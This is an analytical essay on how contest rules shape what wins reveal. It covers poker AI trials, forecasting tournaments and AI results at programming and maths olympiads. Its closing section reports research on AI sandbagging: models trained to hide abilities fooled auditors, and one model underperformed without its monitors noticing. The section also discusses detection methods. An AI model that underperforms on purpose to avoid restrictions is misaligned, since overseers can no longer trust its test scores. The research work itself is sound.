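A prize for finishing in the top three usually encourages players to take risks, but here the researchers ranked the players by AIVAT and told them so when they registered. If a player went all in and got a lucky card, AIVAT removed most of the gain. That made gambling much less useful and the prizes more dependent on average play.

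The prizes gave players who were far behind little reason to continue, and only 11 finished. DeepStack beat those 11 by an estimated 394 mbb per hand, compared with 486 across all 33 players. The other 22 played about 11,850 hands in total and, judging from the two averages, lost about 740 mbb per hand, almost as much as if they had folded every time. Some may have been much weaker, and others may have stopped trying or quit because they were losing. The 394 figure is therefore a better estimate of DeepStack's advantage over committed opponents, although it leaves out people who tried hard and gave up.

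Even the lower figure is very large. DeepStack beat 10 of the 11 finishers by a statistically significant margin, and even the best of the 11 lost by an estimated 70 mbb per hand. But these professionals, unlike the people who played Claudico, did not specialize in the two-player game.

### Libratus against the specialists

Libratus, Carnegie Mellon's next program, played four specialists in January 2017, including Kim and Les again. It won by 147 mbb per hand over 120,000 hands and beat each of them individually. The reported p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 40 mbb per hand, so luck is very unlikely to explain the win.

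The humans were again competing with one another for money. Each received at least $20,000, and they divided another $120,000 according to how far they finished ahead of the worst of the four. The last-placed player could again gamble without risking any pay. "Here, at least I'm not losing any money," Les said in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. This could have made the humans somewhat bolder than they would be with their own money, but it is hard to see how it could explain all four losing.

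The average also covers more than one version of the program, because each night Libratus worked out better responses to bet sizes the humans had used often that day. The humans were learning too, so treating all 120,000 hands as independent is only an approximation. The result measures how well Libratus did while both sides adapted.

### Pluribus lost chips but won after correction

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed after Libratus, played six-player hold'em. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time from a group of 13. It lost an average of 70 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 88. After applying AIVAT, the researchers estimated that it won an average of 48 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 25.

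These figures are compatible because the chip count was so uncertain, but they lead to very different conclusions. By the normal approximation, the chip count favours a Pluribus that loses 50 mbb per hand on average over one that wins 50 by about 2.5 to 1, while the AIVAT estimate favours the winning version by about 2,000 to 1.

Public accounts made the correction easy to miss. Facebook AI, which took part in the project, said that Pluribus would have won about $5 per hand if each chip had been worth a dollar. At those stakes, it actually lost about $7 per hand. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* quotes Brown as saying that Pluribus "was making a lot of money" against humans. That was true of its estimated long-run average, but it lost chips in this experiment.

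The researchers used a one-sided test, which gave a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided test would give about 0.055, just short of significance at the 95% level. If Ganzfried's figures for Claudico come from a two-sided test, Claudico's loss would have passed the one-sided test that Pluribus's win passed, and it would be inconsistent to call the loss a tie and the win proof of superiority on significance alone. The second experiment strengthens the case for Pluribus, because five copies of it beat one human by an average of 32 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 15.

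The pay also differed between the experiments. In the first, the humans shared $50,000, each receiving $0.40 to $1.60 per hand depending on performance. This came closer to rewarding average winnings than a first-place prize would have, although a player could also earn more by beating the other humans at the table.

In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands. Each received $2,000, and whoever did better received another $2,000. The bonus rewarded finishing first, but neither player knew the other's score, so they could not adjust their risks to it. AIVAT also removed much of the benefit of a lucky gamble. Ferguson lost 25 mbb per hand and Elias lost 40, but the difference was half its standard error, so luck could easily have decided the bonus. Ferguson played more cautiously and tended to fold in difficult, unfamiliar situations.

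### Choosing the estimates in advance

AIVAT is fair only if the researchers choose their estimates of each position before they see the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, showed the problem using the hands from Pluribus's main experiment, adjusting the estimates afterwards to make the results look as consistent as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss.

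Kim and Sandholm also adjusted the estimates to produce a chosen conclusion. For every player, they could find one set of estimates that "proved" a win and another that "proved" a loss, both with overwhelming statistical significance. They stress that the original Pluribus result was correct and that they know of no study that cheated in this way. The danger is similar to that of choosing between AlphaGo's formal and informal games after seeing the scores, but much greater because AIVAT allows many more choices.

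Kim and Sandholm also tested giving less weight to hands whose estimates are uncertain, so that fewer hands are needed. They report needing 43% fewer hands than their own method without the weights, but that method was less precise than simply counting chips. Compared with counting chips, the reduction is about 27%. The weights can also introduce a bias, although Kim and Sandholm estimated it to be small.

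They could not repeat the original correction because they did not have Pluribus's action probabilities. Using their weighted method to correct only for the cards, they estimated that Pluribus lost 22 mbb per hand, with a standard error of 75. This estimate is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the published gain of 48. Checking that figure requires the program's strategy as well as the record of the hands.

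## Tournaments, prizes for rank and medal cutoffs

AIVAT, which corrects scores for luck, removed most of the incentive to gamble for the top-three prizes in the DeepStack study. Few tournaments make such a correction, and in those that don't, an entrant may improve its chance of finishing first by playing in a style that lowers its average score.

Suppose 100 equal entrants produce scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of 100 such scores averages about 2.5, so a newcomer needs roughly that much to win. The newcomer can submit a safe entry, with the same mean and standard deviation as everyone else's, or a risky one, with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The safe entry must score 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, which happens 0.6% of the time. The risky entry must score only (2.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5 standard deviations above its mean, which happens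 6.7% of the time.

| Score needed | Safe entry succeeds | Risky entry succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 16% | 23% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 6.7% |

The entry with the lower average is 11 times as likely to reach 2.5, so an observer who knows only that one of the two reached it would favour that entry. Average scores would eventually show which entry is better, but each style would need about 80 tournaments before the half-point gap was twice its standard error.

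The advantage disappears if everyone takes the same risk. Each of the 100 entrants is back to a 1% chance of winning, and the average score has fallen by half a point. Nobody can return to safe play without giving up on first place, because the best of 100 risky entries averages about 4.5, a score that a safe entry would reach about three times in a million.

### When a rank prize rewards risk

Economists have studied this problem mainly as a question of how firms should pay their staff. In *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, Hvide (2002) models workers who compete for prizes based on rank and choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort.

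Effort falls because it has less effect on who wins when luck plays a larger part. If two equal contestants' scores each have a spread of 1 point, one who improves by a tenth of a point raises their chance of winning from 50% to 52.8%. If each has a spread of 2 points, the same improvement raises it only to 51.4%. Hvide proposes giving the top prize to the most moderate result, so that an extreme gamble is useless. This can restore effort, but it would hardly suit a contest meant to find the best performer.

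*Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, by Anil Gaba, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler, shows that a contestant should prefer a wider spread of possible results when fewer than half the field will win, and a narrower one when more than half will. With few winners, the score needed to win is above the average, so a wider spread makes reaching it more likely. The opposite holds with many winners, because the score needed is then below the average.

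For example, suppose a twelfth of contestants receive gold medals and half receive at least a bronze. If an average contestant doubles the spread of their results without changing the mean, their chance of gold rises from 8% to 24%, but their chance of at least a bronze stays at 50%.

In *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004) advise maximum variability for a contestant with a low average, a large handicap to overcome or a poor score so far, and minimum variability for one in a strong position. For contestants in between, moderate variability is sometimes best.

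A contestant who usually finishes comfortably above a medal cutoff should therefore play safe, unlike one chasing first place. If the cutoff is one standard deviation below her average, the safe entry in the table reaches it 84% of the time and the risky one 60%. She may turn down a style with a slightly higher average if its spread is much wider. Her medal is therefore good evidence that she can reach the cutoff, but poor evidence of how far above it she could score.

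Hvide's pessimistic conclusion about effort depends on the kind of risk contestants can take. In *Gambling in Contests* (2022), they can exchange the points their effort is worth for any fair gamble that can't take their score below zero. Someone with 10 points could take an even chance of 20 or 0. With 11 points, the chance of reaching 20 would be 55%, so extra effort still helps. The paper finds that allowing such gambles can raise both effort and earnings, compared with a contest in which the hardest worker always wins.

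*Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) shows that when contestants choose both their effort and their risk, giving the whole prize to the winner produces the most effort for a wide range of costs. An organiser who wants hard work may therefore have good reason to offer a single large prize, but measuring strength from the winning score remains a problem because the score includes the result of a gamble.

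### Honest forecasts and rank prizes

Forecasting tournaments ask people and AI systems for the probability of future events. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The Brier score, a common example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. If a forecaster believes the probability is p and reports r, the average penalty is

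p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is lowest when r equals p. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 60% chance and reports 60% expects a penalty of 0.24. Reporting 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.40.

A prize for the best score can remove the incentive to report honestly. Suppose nine forecasters have given probabilities ranging from 50% to 80% for an event, and a tenth believes the probability is 60%. If she reports 60%, someone else will score better whether or not the event occurs. If she reports 81%, her expected penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.28, but she wins whenever the event occurs, which by her own estimate is 60% of the time.

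She might even do best by reporting the opposite of what she believes. If the other nine had all reported 100% and the winners shared the prize equally, joining them would earn her an average of 6% of the prize, while reporting 0% would give her a 40% chance of winning all of it.

Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler found in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (2007) that a forecaster who wants to beat others should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, even under a proper scoring rule. The winner of such a tournament may therefore be a good forecaster who was willing to exaggerate, and anyone relying on the winner's probabilities will be too confident. Other ways of awarding a single prize can restore the incentive to forecast honestly.

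More questions make exaggeration less attractive. Suppose that 100 independent events each have a 60% chance of happening, and that first place in a large field requires a total penalty of 21 or less. An honest forecaster averages 24 and reaches the target about 0.1% of the time. A forecaster who reports 80% for every event averages 28 but reaches it almost 1% of the time. With 400 events, a target of 90 is about as hard for the honest forecaster, but the exaggerator reaches it only about 0.01% of the time. This happens because the extra penalty from exaggerating grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the variation due to luck grows only with the square root of that number.

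Metaculus, a forecasting website whose tournaments include both people and AI systems, compares each forecaster's logarithmic score, another proper rule, with those of the other forecasters. It adds up the results and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of each positive total. A forecaster with an even chance of 0 or 200 points would earn about twice as much on average as one who always scored 100. Squaring therefore also rewards spread in scores, though less sharply than a single prize for first place does.

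In the site's summer 2025 cup, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished an impressive eighth in a field of more than 500. Totals depend on how many questions a forecaster answers and how often they update their forecasts, as well as on accuracy, so a program has an advantage because it doesn't tire. Comparing Mantic with a given person only on the questions both answered would be better evidence of who judges probabilities more accurately.

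### Wrong submissions and partial credit

Programming contests usually rank entrants by points or problems solved, but they treat failed attempts very differently. Teams of three university students share one computer in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), while school students compete individually in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The Japanese company AtCoder holds annual finals with separate algorithm and heuristic divisions. The heuristic division sets an optimisation problem whose perfect solution is out of reach, so contestants look for a good one.

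| Contest | Basis of the ranking | Cost of a wrong submission | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICPC | Problems solved, then total time | 20 minutes, if the team later solves the problem | None |
| IOI | Total points | None, within a limit of 50 submissions | Points for easier versions of a problem |
| AtCoder heuristic final | Quality of the solution | Mainly the time spent | Every improvement counts |

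An ICPC team gets nothing for a program that handles only most cases, so late in the contest it should submit even a doubtful program if it has no better use for the time. At the IOI, a contestant can collect points for an easy version of a problem and then attempt the full one without risking those points. The IOI's rule measures ability in more detail, because it distinguishes someone who nearly solved a problem from someone who had no idea how to solve it.

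Unpenalised submissions also favour whoever can produce many different programs quickly. If each program has an independent 5% chance of being right, 50 submissions give a 92% chance that at least one is. A person would have to write one every six minutes to use all 50 in five hours. The same limit therefore constrains an AI system much more than a human, who will normally run out of time first.

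### AI results at the ICPC and the IOI

OpenAI entered the online AI track of the IOI in 2025, with the same five hours and 50 submissions as the human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that the system would have ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants. OpenAI used an ensemble of general models. Its 2024 system, which used a model trained specially for that year's contest, narrowly missed a bronze medal and ranked around the middle of the field.

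The next month, OpenAI and Google tested systems on the twelve problems of the ICPC finals. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025) reports that 139 university teams had five hours to solve them. OpenAI's system solved all twelve. *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals* reports that the best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven.

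Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten ICPC problems in a combined time of 677 minutes, which would have placed it second. The total is longer than the contest because the ICPC adds up the time from the start to each correct solution, plus any penalties.

Neither system had an official place. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI sent its programs to an ICPC judge, who evaluated them in parallel with the human entries. VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025) notes that the models technically did not compete alongside the teams, although the ICPC set the rules for their participation and supervised it.

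OpenAI's perfect score combined the results of two models. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the hardest one after nine submissions. If eight of them were wrong, the ICPC rules would add 160 minutes to the total time, but OpenAI would still have finished first because no team solved all twelve problems. The result is strong evidence about what the whole system could do in five hours, but weaker evidence about what either model could do alone or what a system could do with as little computing power as a student team.

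Later models do even better on such problems. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100% on a benchmark of informatics olympiad problems, according to Vals AI's *IOI* (2026). By comparison, Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) gives the winning human score that August as 498.27, and full marks at the IOI are 600. A benchmark has no rival entrants and awards no places, so it measures how well models solve these problems without a contest's incentives.

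### AtCoder's finals

In AtCoder's 2025 heuristic final, an OpenAI model worked for ten hours without human help. It led early but finished second to a programmer known as Psyho. The model and the human contestants could all keep improving their solutions until the end, so second place is good evidence that the model was close to the best humans at this kind of problem over ten hours.

An OpenAI system played an exhibition match against the human finalists in the 2026 algorithm final. The system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that two of the problems were unusually hard even for AtCoder. Two hours into the contest, the system had made several unsuccessful attempts at both. It solved one after about three hours and the other later.

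The organisers offered 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI. A finalist who cared only about this award would have had no reason to protect second place. OpenAI's team had expected the system to solve everything, so that finalist's best plan might have been to start with the hardest problems and hope to perform exceptionally well. Most finalists probably also cared about their rank among the humans, which would have made them more cautious. The award therefore makes the size of the AI's lead a little less informative, but it is unlikely to explain a 4,000-point gap.

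Computing power is harder to account for. An OpenAI researcher said that the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program that let it use more computing during the contest. The system had no internet access. OpenAI seems not to have published how much computing it used, so the match shows what the system could do in a fixed time but not how efficiently it did so.

Different problems were also hard for the system and for the humans. No human solved problem C, but the system solved it early, along with the two easier ones. A contest of problems like C would have exaggerated the system's lead, and a contest of problems that delayed the system for hours might have reduced that lead.

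### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. Contestants must write full proofs, and graders award partial credit. A perfect score is 42, but the cutoff for a gold medal is not fixed.

Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, explains how the IMO jury sets the cutoffs. No more than half the contestants may receive medals unless two-thirds of the jury agree to exceed that limit. The jury must divide the medals into gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of roughly 1:2:3, so about a twelfth of contestants receive gold. Since 2015, jury members have voted using charts that show the number of medals but not the corresponding scores, which makes it harder to vote for a boundary that would help their own team.

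The cutoff depends on how hard humans find that year's problems. The table combines Myers' medal counts with cutoffs from Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* and the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026).

| Year | Gold cutoff | Gold medals | Share of contestants | Would four perfect solutions (28 points) earn gold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 52 | 8.4% | Yes |
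| 2022 | 34 | 44 | 7.5% | No |
| 2024 | 29 | 58 | 9.5% | No |
| 2025 | 35 | 72 | 11.4% | No |
| 2026 | 29 | 55 | 8.3% | No |

In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems and scored 28, one point short of gold. The same score would have earned gold in 2021, when the cutoff was 24. One member of the British team in 2026 also solved four problems completely, earned one more point for partial progress on another, and won gold with 29.

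At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five problems and scored 35, the gold cutoff. Forty-six contestants also scored 35 and 26 scored higher, so the two systems would have tied for 27th place. If the jury had raised the cutoff by one point, it would have awarded 26 gold medals instead of 72, and the same proofs would have earned silver. A gold-medal result therefore doesn't show how many people did better or how close the systems were to a lower medal.

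A medal also does not show which problems were hard for AI. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* called medals "a fickle metric", because the cutoff depends only on human scores, while people and AI systems find different problems difficult. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argued that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than any they had solved.

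If that is right, a system that had barely improved and one that had improved considerably would both have scored about 35. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities would be close to 1, even though the step from silver to gold looked like a breakthrough. There was real progress in speed, however. Google's 2024 system needed two to three days of computation, while its 2025 system finished within the 4.5 hours that contestants have for each day's three problems.

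### Grading and full marks

A system that scores exactly at the cutoff would lose its medal if a stricter grader deducted a single point. If each of the five proofs had an independent 5% chance of losing a point under normal IMO marking, a system with 35 points would keep its gold only 77% of the time.

Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that Google entered officially and the IMO certified its results, while OpenAI tested its own model. Three former IMO medallists graded each of OpenAI's proofs, according to AFP (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) described its own results as officially graded and certified.

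Some people who attended the contest disputed what official grading meant. *IMO 2025* (2025), a personal account of the event, objects that consulting a few individual graders is very different from using channels that all the officials have endorsed. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives at the closing party asking graders to mark AI solutions on the spot. Normally, several graders use a confidential marking scheme and discuss the work to keep marks consistent. These accounts weaken the claim that people and AI systems faced the same standard, though they don't show that any AI proof was wrong.

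IMO president Gregor Dolinar said the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in The Sizzle, warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and students when the companies had chosen their own test methods. Each company could also decide whether to announce its result, so the published scores may have been better than those of the tested systems as a whole.

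The 2026 contest set clearer conditions. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026) reports that companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and then had a set time to submit solutions. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company also known as RedNote, said the rules strictly banned human intervention and that it had sent its solutions to the organisers for grading.

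Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 and a Huawei system called Celia both had perfect scores of 42. Chen (2026) also reports, in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, that the Xiaohongshu model was the lightest of three in its family. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, so either system would have tied for first place. The label "gold" would not distinguish that result from a score of 29.

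Doubts about grading matter much less than in 2025, because a system with 42 points could lose 13 and still earn gold. But a perfect score, like a 3–0 sweep, shows only a minimum level of ability. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other AI models and reported that they all scored 42 too, so the contest can no longer show which of these models is best at mathematics.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong grading

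A guess at an IMO problem earns little because contestants have to prove their answers. But many AI benchmarks check only the final answer, and give one point if it is right and nothing if it is wrong or missing. An unsure AI system therefore loses nothing by guessing, even if its chance of being right is 1%.

Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that grading that gives no credit for blank answers helps explain why language models confidently state false answers when they could admit that they don't know. A system that developers select for its benchmark scores is in the same position as a student taking a test graded this way.

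Suppose one system answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and leaves the rest blank. Another answers 55 correctly and guesses on the other 45, getting nine of those right. The table shows how a penalty for wrong answers changes their scores.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Knows 60, leaves 40 blank | Knows 55, guesses 45 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 64 |
| 1 point | 60 | 28 |
| 3 points | 60 | −44 |

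Without a penalty for wrong answers, a system that knows less can rank first by guessing more often. If a right answer earns one point, a blank earns zero and a wrong answer loses c points, then answering with a probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) points on average. Answering is better than leaving a blank only when p is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for a penalty of three.

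Kalai and colleagues propose stating this confidence threshold in a benchmark's instructions. If the threshold is t, the matching penalty for a wrong answer is t/(1 − t), so a threshold of 90% requires a penalty of nine points. Telling every system the rule in advance matters because a system that answers as if there were no penalty will guess and look less reliable than it could have been.

A fixed penalty still reveals only whether the system's confidence is above the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, a system earns the same point for a correct answer whether it was 76% or 99% sure. Under a proper scoring rule, the system reports the probability itself, which can distinguish these answers as long as the prize depends on the score and not on who finishes first.

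## Rules under which playing to pass also shows strength

A pass under a given rule is evidence of strength if a strong contestant would pass more often than a weak one when each uses the strategy most likely to pass. The strong contestant's pass rate divided by the weak one's is the likelihood ratio from a pass.

The table applies this test to players who win 55% and 45% of the games they play to win. The last column assumes that both players can also draw any game at will, with a draw worth half a point.

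| What a player needs to pass | 45% player passes (no draws) | 55% player passes (no draws) | Likelihood ratio (no draws) | Likelihood ratio (draws at will) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win one game | 45% | 55% | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Win a best-of-five match | 41% | 59% | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| Plus score in one block of 30 games | 23% | 64% | 2.8 | 1.22 |
| Plus score in at least one of three blocks | 55% | 96% | 1.75 | 1.01 |
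| Overall lead with ten wins, unlimited play | 60% | 100% | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Without draws, each net win multiplies the ratio by 1.22, so a 3–2 win in a best-of-five match has a ratio of 1.22, a 3–1 win 1.49 and a 3–0 win 1.83. Someone who knows only which side won has to average over these scores, which gives 1.46.

A block of 30 games does better because the narrowest winning score, 16–14, requires a margin of two wins, and a score of 20–10 has a ratio of 7.4. Allowing three blocks lowers the ratio to 1.75 because a player who passes may have failed earlier blocks. With unlimited play, the stronger player always passes eventually, but the weaker one often does too, sometimes at a score like 25–24, which has a ratio of only 1.22.

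The option to draw changes the three middle rows. Both players should protect a one-game lead by drawing the remaining games, as in the queen-for-knight challenge. A player who passes then always has exactly one more win than losses, so passing a 30-game block is no better evidence than winning a single game. The weaker player passes 76% of the time and the stronger one 93%. With three blocks, both pass almost every time.

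A draw doesn't help in the first and last rows, because it neither wins a game nor creates a lead. Most real contests probably fall between the two columns.

### Equal pay for every point

Organisers can remove the incentive to switch styles by paying the same amount for every point and having the contestants play every scheduled game. Half a point is then worth as much to a player who is three games ahead as to one who is three behind.

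Anselmi and Gaujal open with the example of a player who wins 45% of games and loses 55% with bold play, and wins 10%, draws 75% and loses 15% with cautious play. In a two-game match, she can play the first game boldly and switch to cautious play only if she wins it. She then wins the match 38% of the time and loses it 30% of the time, but averages only 0.91 points. Two cautious games would average 0.95. If she were paid per point, she would play cautiously throughout, and her average score would correctly place her about 17 Elo points below her opponent.

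No plan can score more on average than using her better style in every game. Whatever has happened so far, the next game adds at most 0.475 points on average, so N games add at most 0.475N points on average.

This rule produces an average with a margin of error instead of a dramatic winner, and organisers have to pay losers too. Some people would rather have a guaranteed $50 than an even chance of $100, so they may draw too often. Organisers can avoid this by offering one prize and making each player's chance of getting it proportional to their points. The incentive then works for any contestant who prefers a larger chance of the prize to a smaller one.

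### Fixed games and a fixed stopping rule

Paying contestants per point gives a misleading average if they can stop after a good start or choose afterwards which games count. Organisers should therefore announce the games, the number of attempts and the stopping rule beforehand.

The stopping rule can also set the pass criterion. In a sequential test to distinguish the 55% player from the 45% player, a contestant passes by getting 15 wins ahead and fails by falling 15 behind. The 55% player is then about 20 times as likely to pass as the 45% player. Drawing at will doesn't change this ratio, because a draw leaves the lead unchanged.

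To see why a weak contestant rarely passes, consider how its likelihood ratio changes after one game. A win multiplies the ratio by 0.55/0.45 and has a probability of 0.45, while a loss multiplies it by 0.45/0.55 and has a probability of 0.55. The average multiplier is

0.45 × (0.55/0.45) + 0.55 × (0.45/0.55) = 1

The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who makes fair bets. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20, since a higher chance would make the bets profitable on average.

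The main drawback is that the test can take a long time, especially because a contestant who is 14 wins behind can delay failure by drawing. Limiting the number of games solves this, as long as the organisers treat an unfinished test as undecided.

### A handicap that moves after every game

The traditional *jūbango* changed the handicap only after one player led by four wins. A faster method raises the handicap one step whenever the stronger side wins and lowers it one step whenever that side loses. Below the break-even handicap, the stronger side wins more often than it loses, so the handicap tends to rise, and above that point it tends to fall. If each step is worth 100 Elo points and there are no draws, in the long run the handicap will be within one step of break-even about 72% of the time and within two steps about 93% of the time.

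The reward must depend on the handicap a contestant reaches. If it depended on the number of games won, a contestant could benefit from losing early to get easier terms. Suppose the stronger side's reward increases with its final handicap. Winning a game leaves the handicap two steps higher than deliberately losing it would. Later games move the handicap only one step at a time, so the lower handicap would have to equal the higher one before it could exceed it. From that point, both would have the same prospects. Losing on purpose therefore can't raise the average final handicap.

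This method needs many games, and the stronger side loses about half of those played near the break-even point. The result also can't be more precise than the handicap steps, which are large if organisers can add only whole stones or pieces.

### Margins with the luck removed

In games with a lot of luck, correcting the margin for luck makes a pass far more informative. Suppose a strong poker program wins 50 mbb per hand on average, a weak one loses 50, and each passes if it finishes ahead after 10,000 hands. The results below are based on the standard deviations reported for AIVAT's test hands.

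| Scoring | Strong program passes | Weak program passes | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 65% | 35% | 1.9 |
| AIVAT | 89% | 11% | 8.5 |

The correction makes gambling less useful without changing which strategy has the highest average winnings. But to apply it, organisers need the program's action probabilities and must fix the position estimates in advance.

### A lottery that keeps forecasts honest

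Forecasting contests need a different solution if only one entrant can win. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) quotes his explanation that he modelled the games and his rivals' likely entries, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

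Paying everyone according to a proper scoring rule would keep forecasters honest, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the winner depends only on the forecasts and the outcomes, some dishonest report must sometimes do at least as well as the honest one. This is because such a rule has a finite number of possible results, while a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities.

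They therefore choose the winner by lottery. Let R be a forecaster's score under a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, such as 1 minus the Brier penalty. With n forecasters, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the other forecasters)

The chances always add up to 1, and none can be negative. A forecaster's report affects only her own R, and a proper rule gives her the highest expected R when she reports what she believes. Reporting honestly therefore also maximises her chance of winning.

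In *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021) describe three people forecasting an event that has a 50% chance of happening. Alice reports 50%, Bob 90% and Charlie 10%. If the best score wins, Alice has no chance, because Bob wins if the event happens and Charlie wins if it doesn't. She could raise her chance to 50% by reporting 0% or 100%. In the lottery, reporting her honest 50% gives her a 38.7% chance of winning, while reporting 100% gives her only 30.3%.

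The lottery's weakness is that the best forecaster often loses. Alice is far more accurate than Bob and Charlie, yet Bob and Charlie each still have a 30.7% chance of winning. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 2% in a field of 100.

For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters still do best by reporting honestly, provided they believe the events are independent. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win.

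This can take a very long time. If one perfect forecaster competes against 99 who are always completely wrong, then after 1,000 events the perfect forecaster has won 20 lotteries on average and each of the others about ten. One of the 99 rivals is often lucky enough to catch up, so the perfect forecaster takes the prize only about 60% of the time.

Frongillo and colleagues show that, with the lottery, the number of events needed to choose a forecaster close to the best grows in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. If everyone were honest, giving the prize to the best score would require a number of events that grows only in proportion to log n. For 100 forecasters, their formulas guarantee a 95% chance of choosing someone whose average squared error is within 0.1 of the best after about 440,000 events with the lottery, compared with about 1,500 with honest forecasters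 and no lottery. Fewer events may be enough in practice, but Landgraf's contest had the equivalent of only 2,278 events for 442 forecasters.

Their alternative adapts a machine learning method called "follow the regularized leader". It also picks the winner partly at random, but each forecaster's chance of winning changes smoothly with their total score. Forecasters may still gain by misreporting their beliefs slightly, but straying too far from them lowers their chance of winning. The number of events needed again grows only with log n, so giving up perfect honesty makes the contest much shorter.

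### Contestants that gain by looking weak

None of these rules works if a low score brings a benefit worth more than the prize. For example, developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards an AI model needs, so a model trying to avoid restrictions could gain by scoring low.

Language models can underperform selectively on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of them trained to hide their ability on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify those models. The second team classified only one of the five correctly at first, and two once it could train the models itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform without them noticing. This is evidence that the model can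 sandbag undetected, but it doesn't show how often the model would do so without such pressure.

Suppose weak models would be 19 times as likely as strong ones to fail a test if every model tried. If a fifth of strong models imitate a weak one perfectly, that ratio falls to about 4. A longer test can't raise it above 5, because that fifth would still fail as often as weak models do. A low score therefore doesn't set an upper bound on what a model can do.

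One way to look for sandbagging is to change what the model expects to happen if it scores high. *Propensities Please* (2026) instructs models to hide dangerous abilities, then compares their answers with and without a warning that high scorers will lose some of those abilities. A lower score with the warning is evidence of underperformance, but a model that suspects a test from the start may hold back in both conditions.

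A very low score can also reveal hidden knowledge. On 100 questions with four options each, a person who guesses will get about 25 right. A score of 10 would suggest that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. Clinicians have long used this check to detect patients who exaggerate their symptoms. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the check can miss them.

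Taylor and colleagues had more success removing sandbagging than detecting it. Training on one correct demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. The researchers had trained these models to sandbag, and warn that sandbagging may be harder to remove from a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

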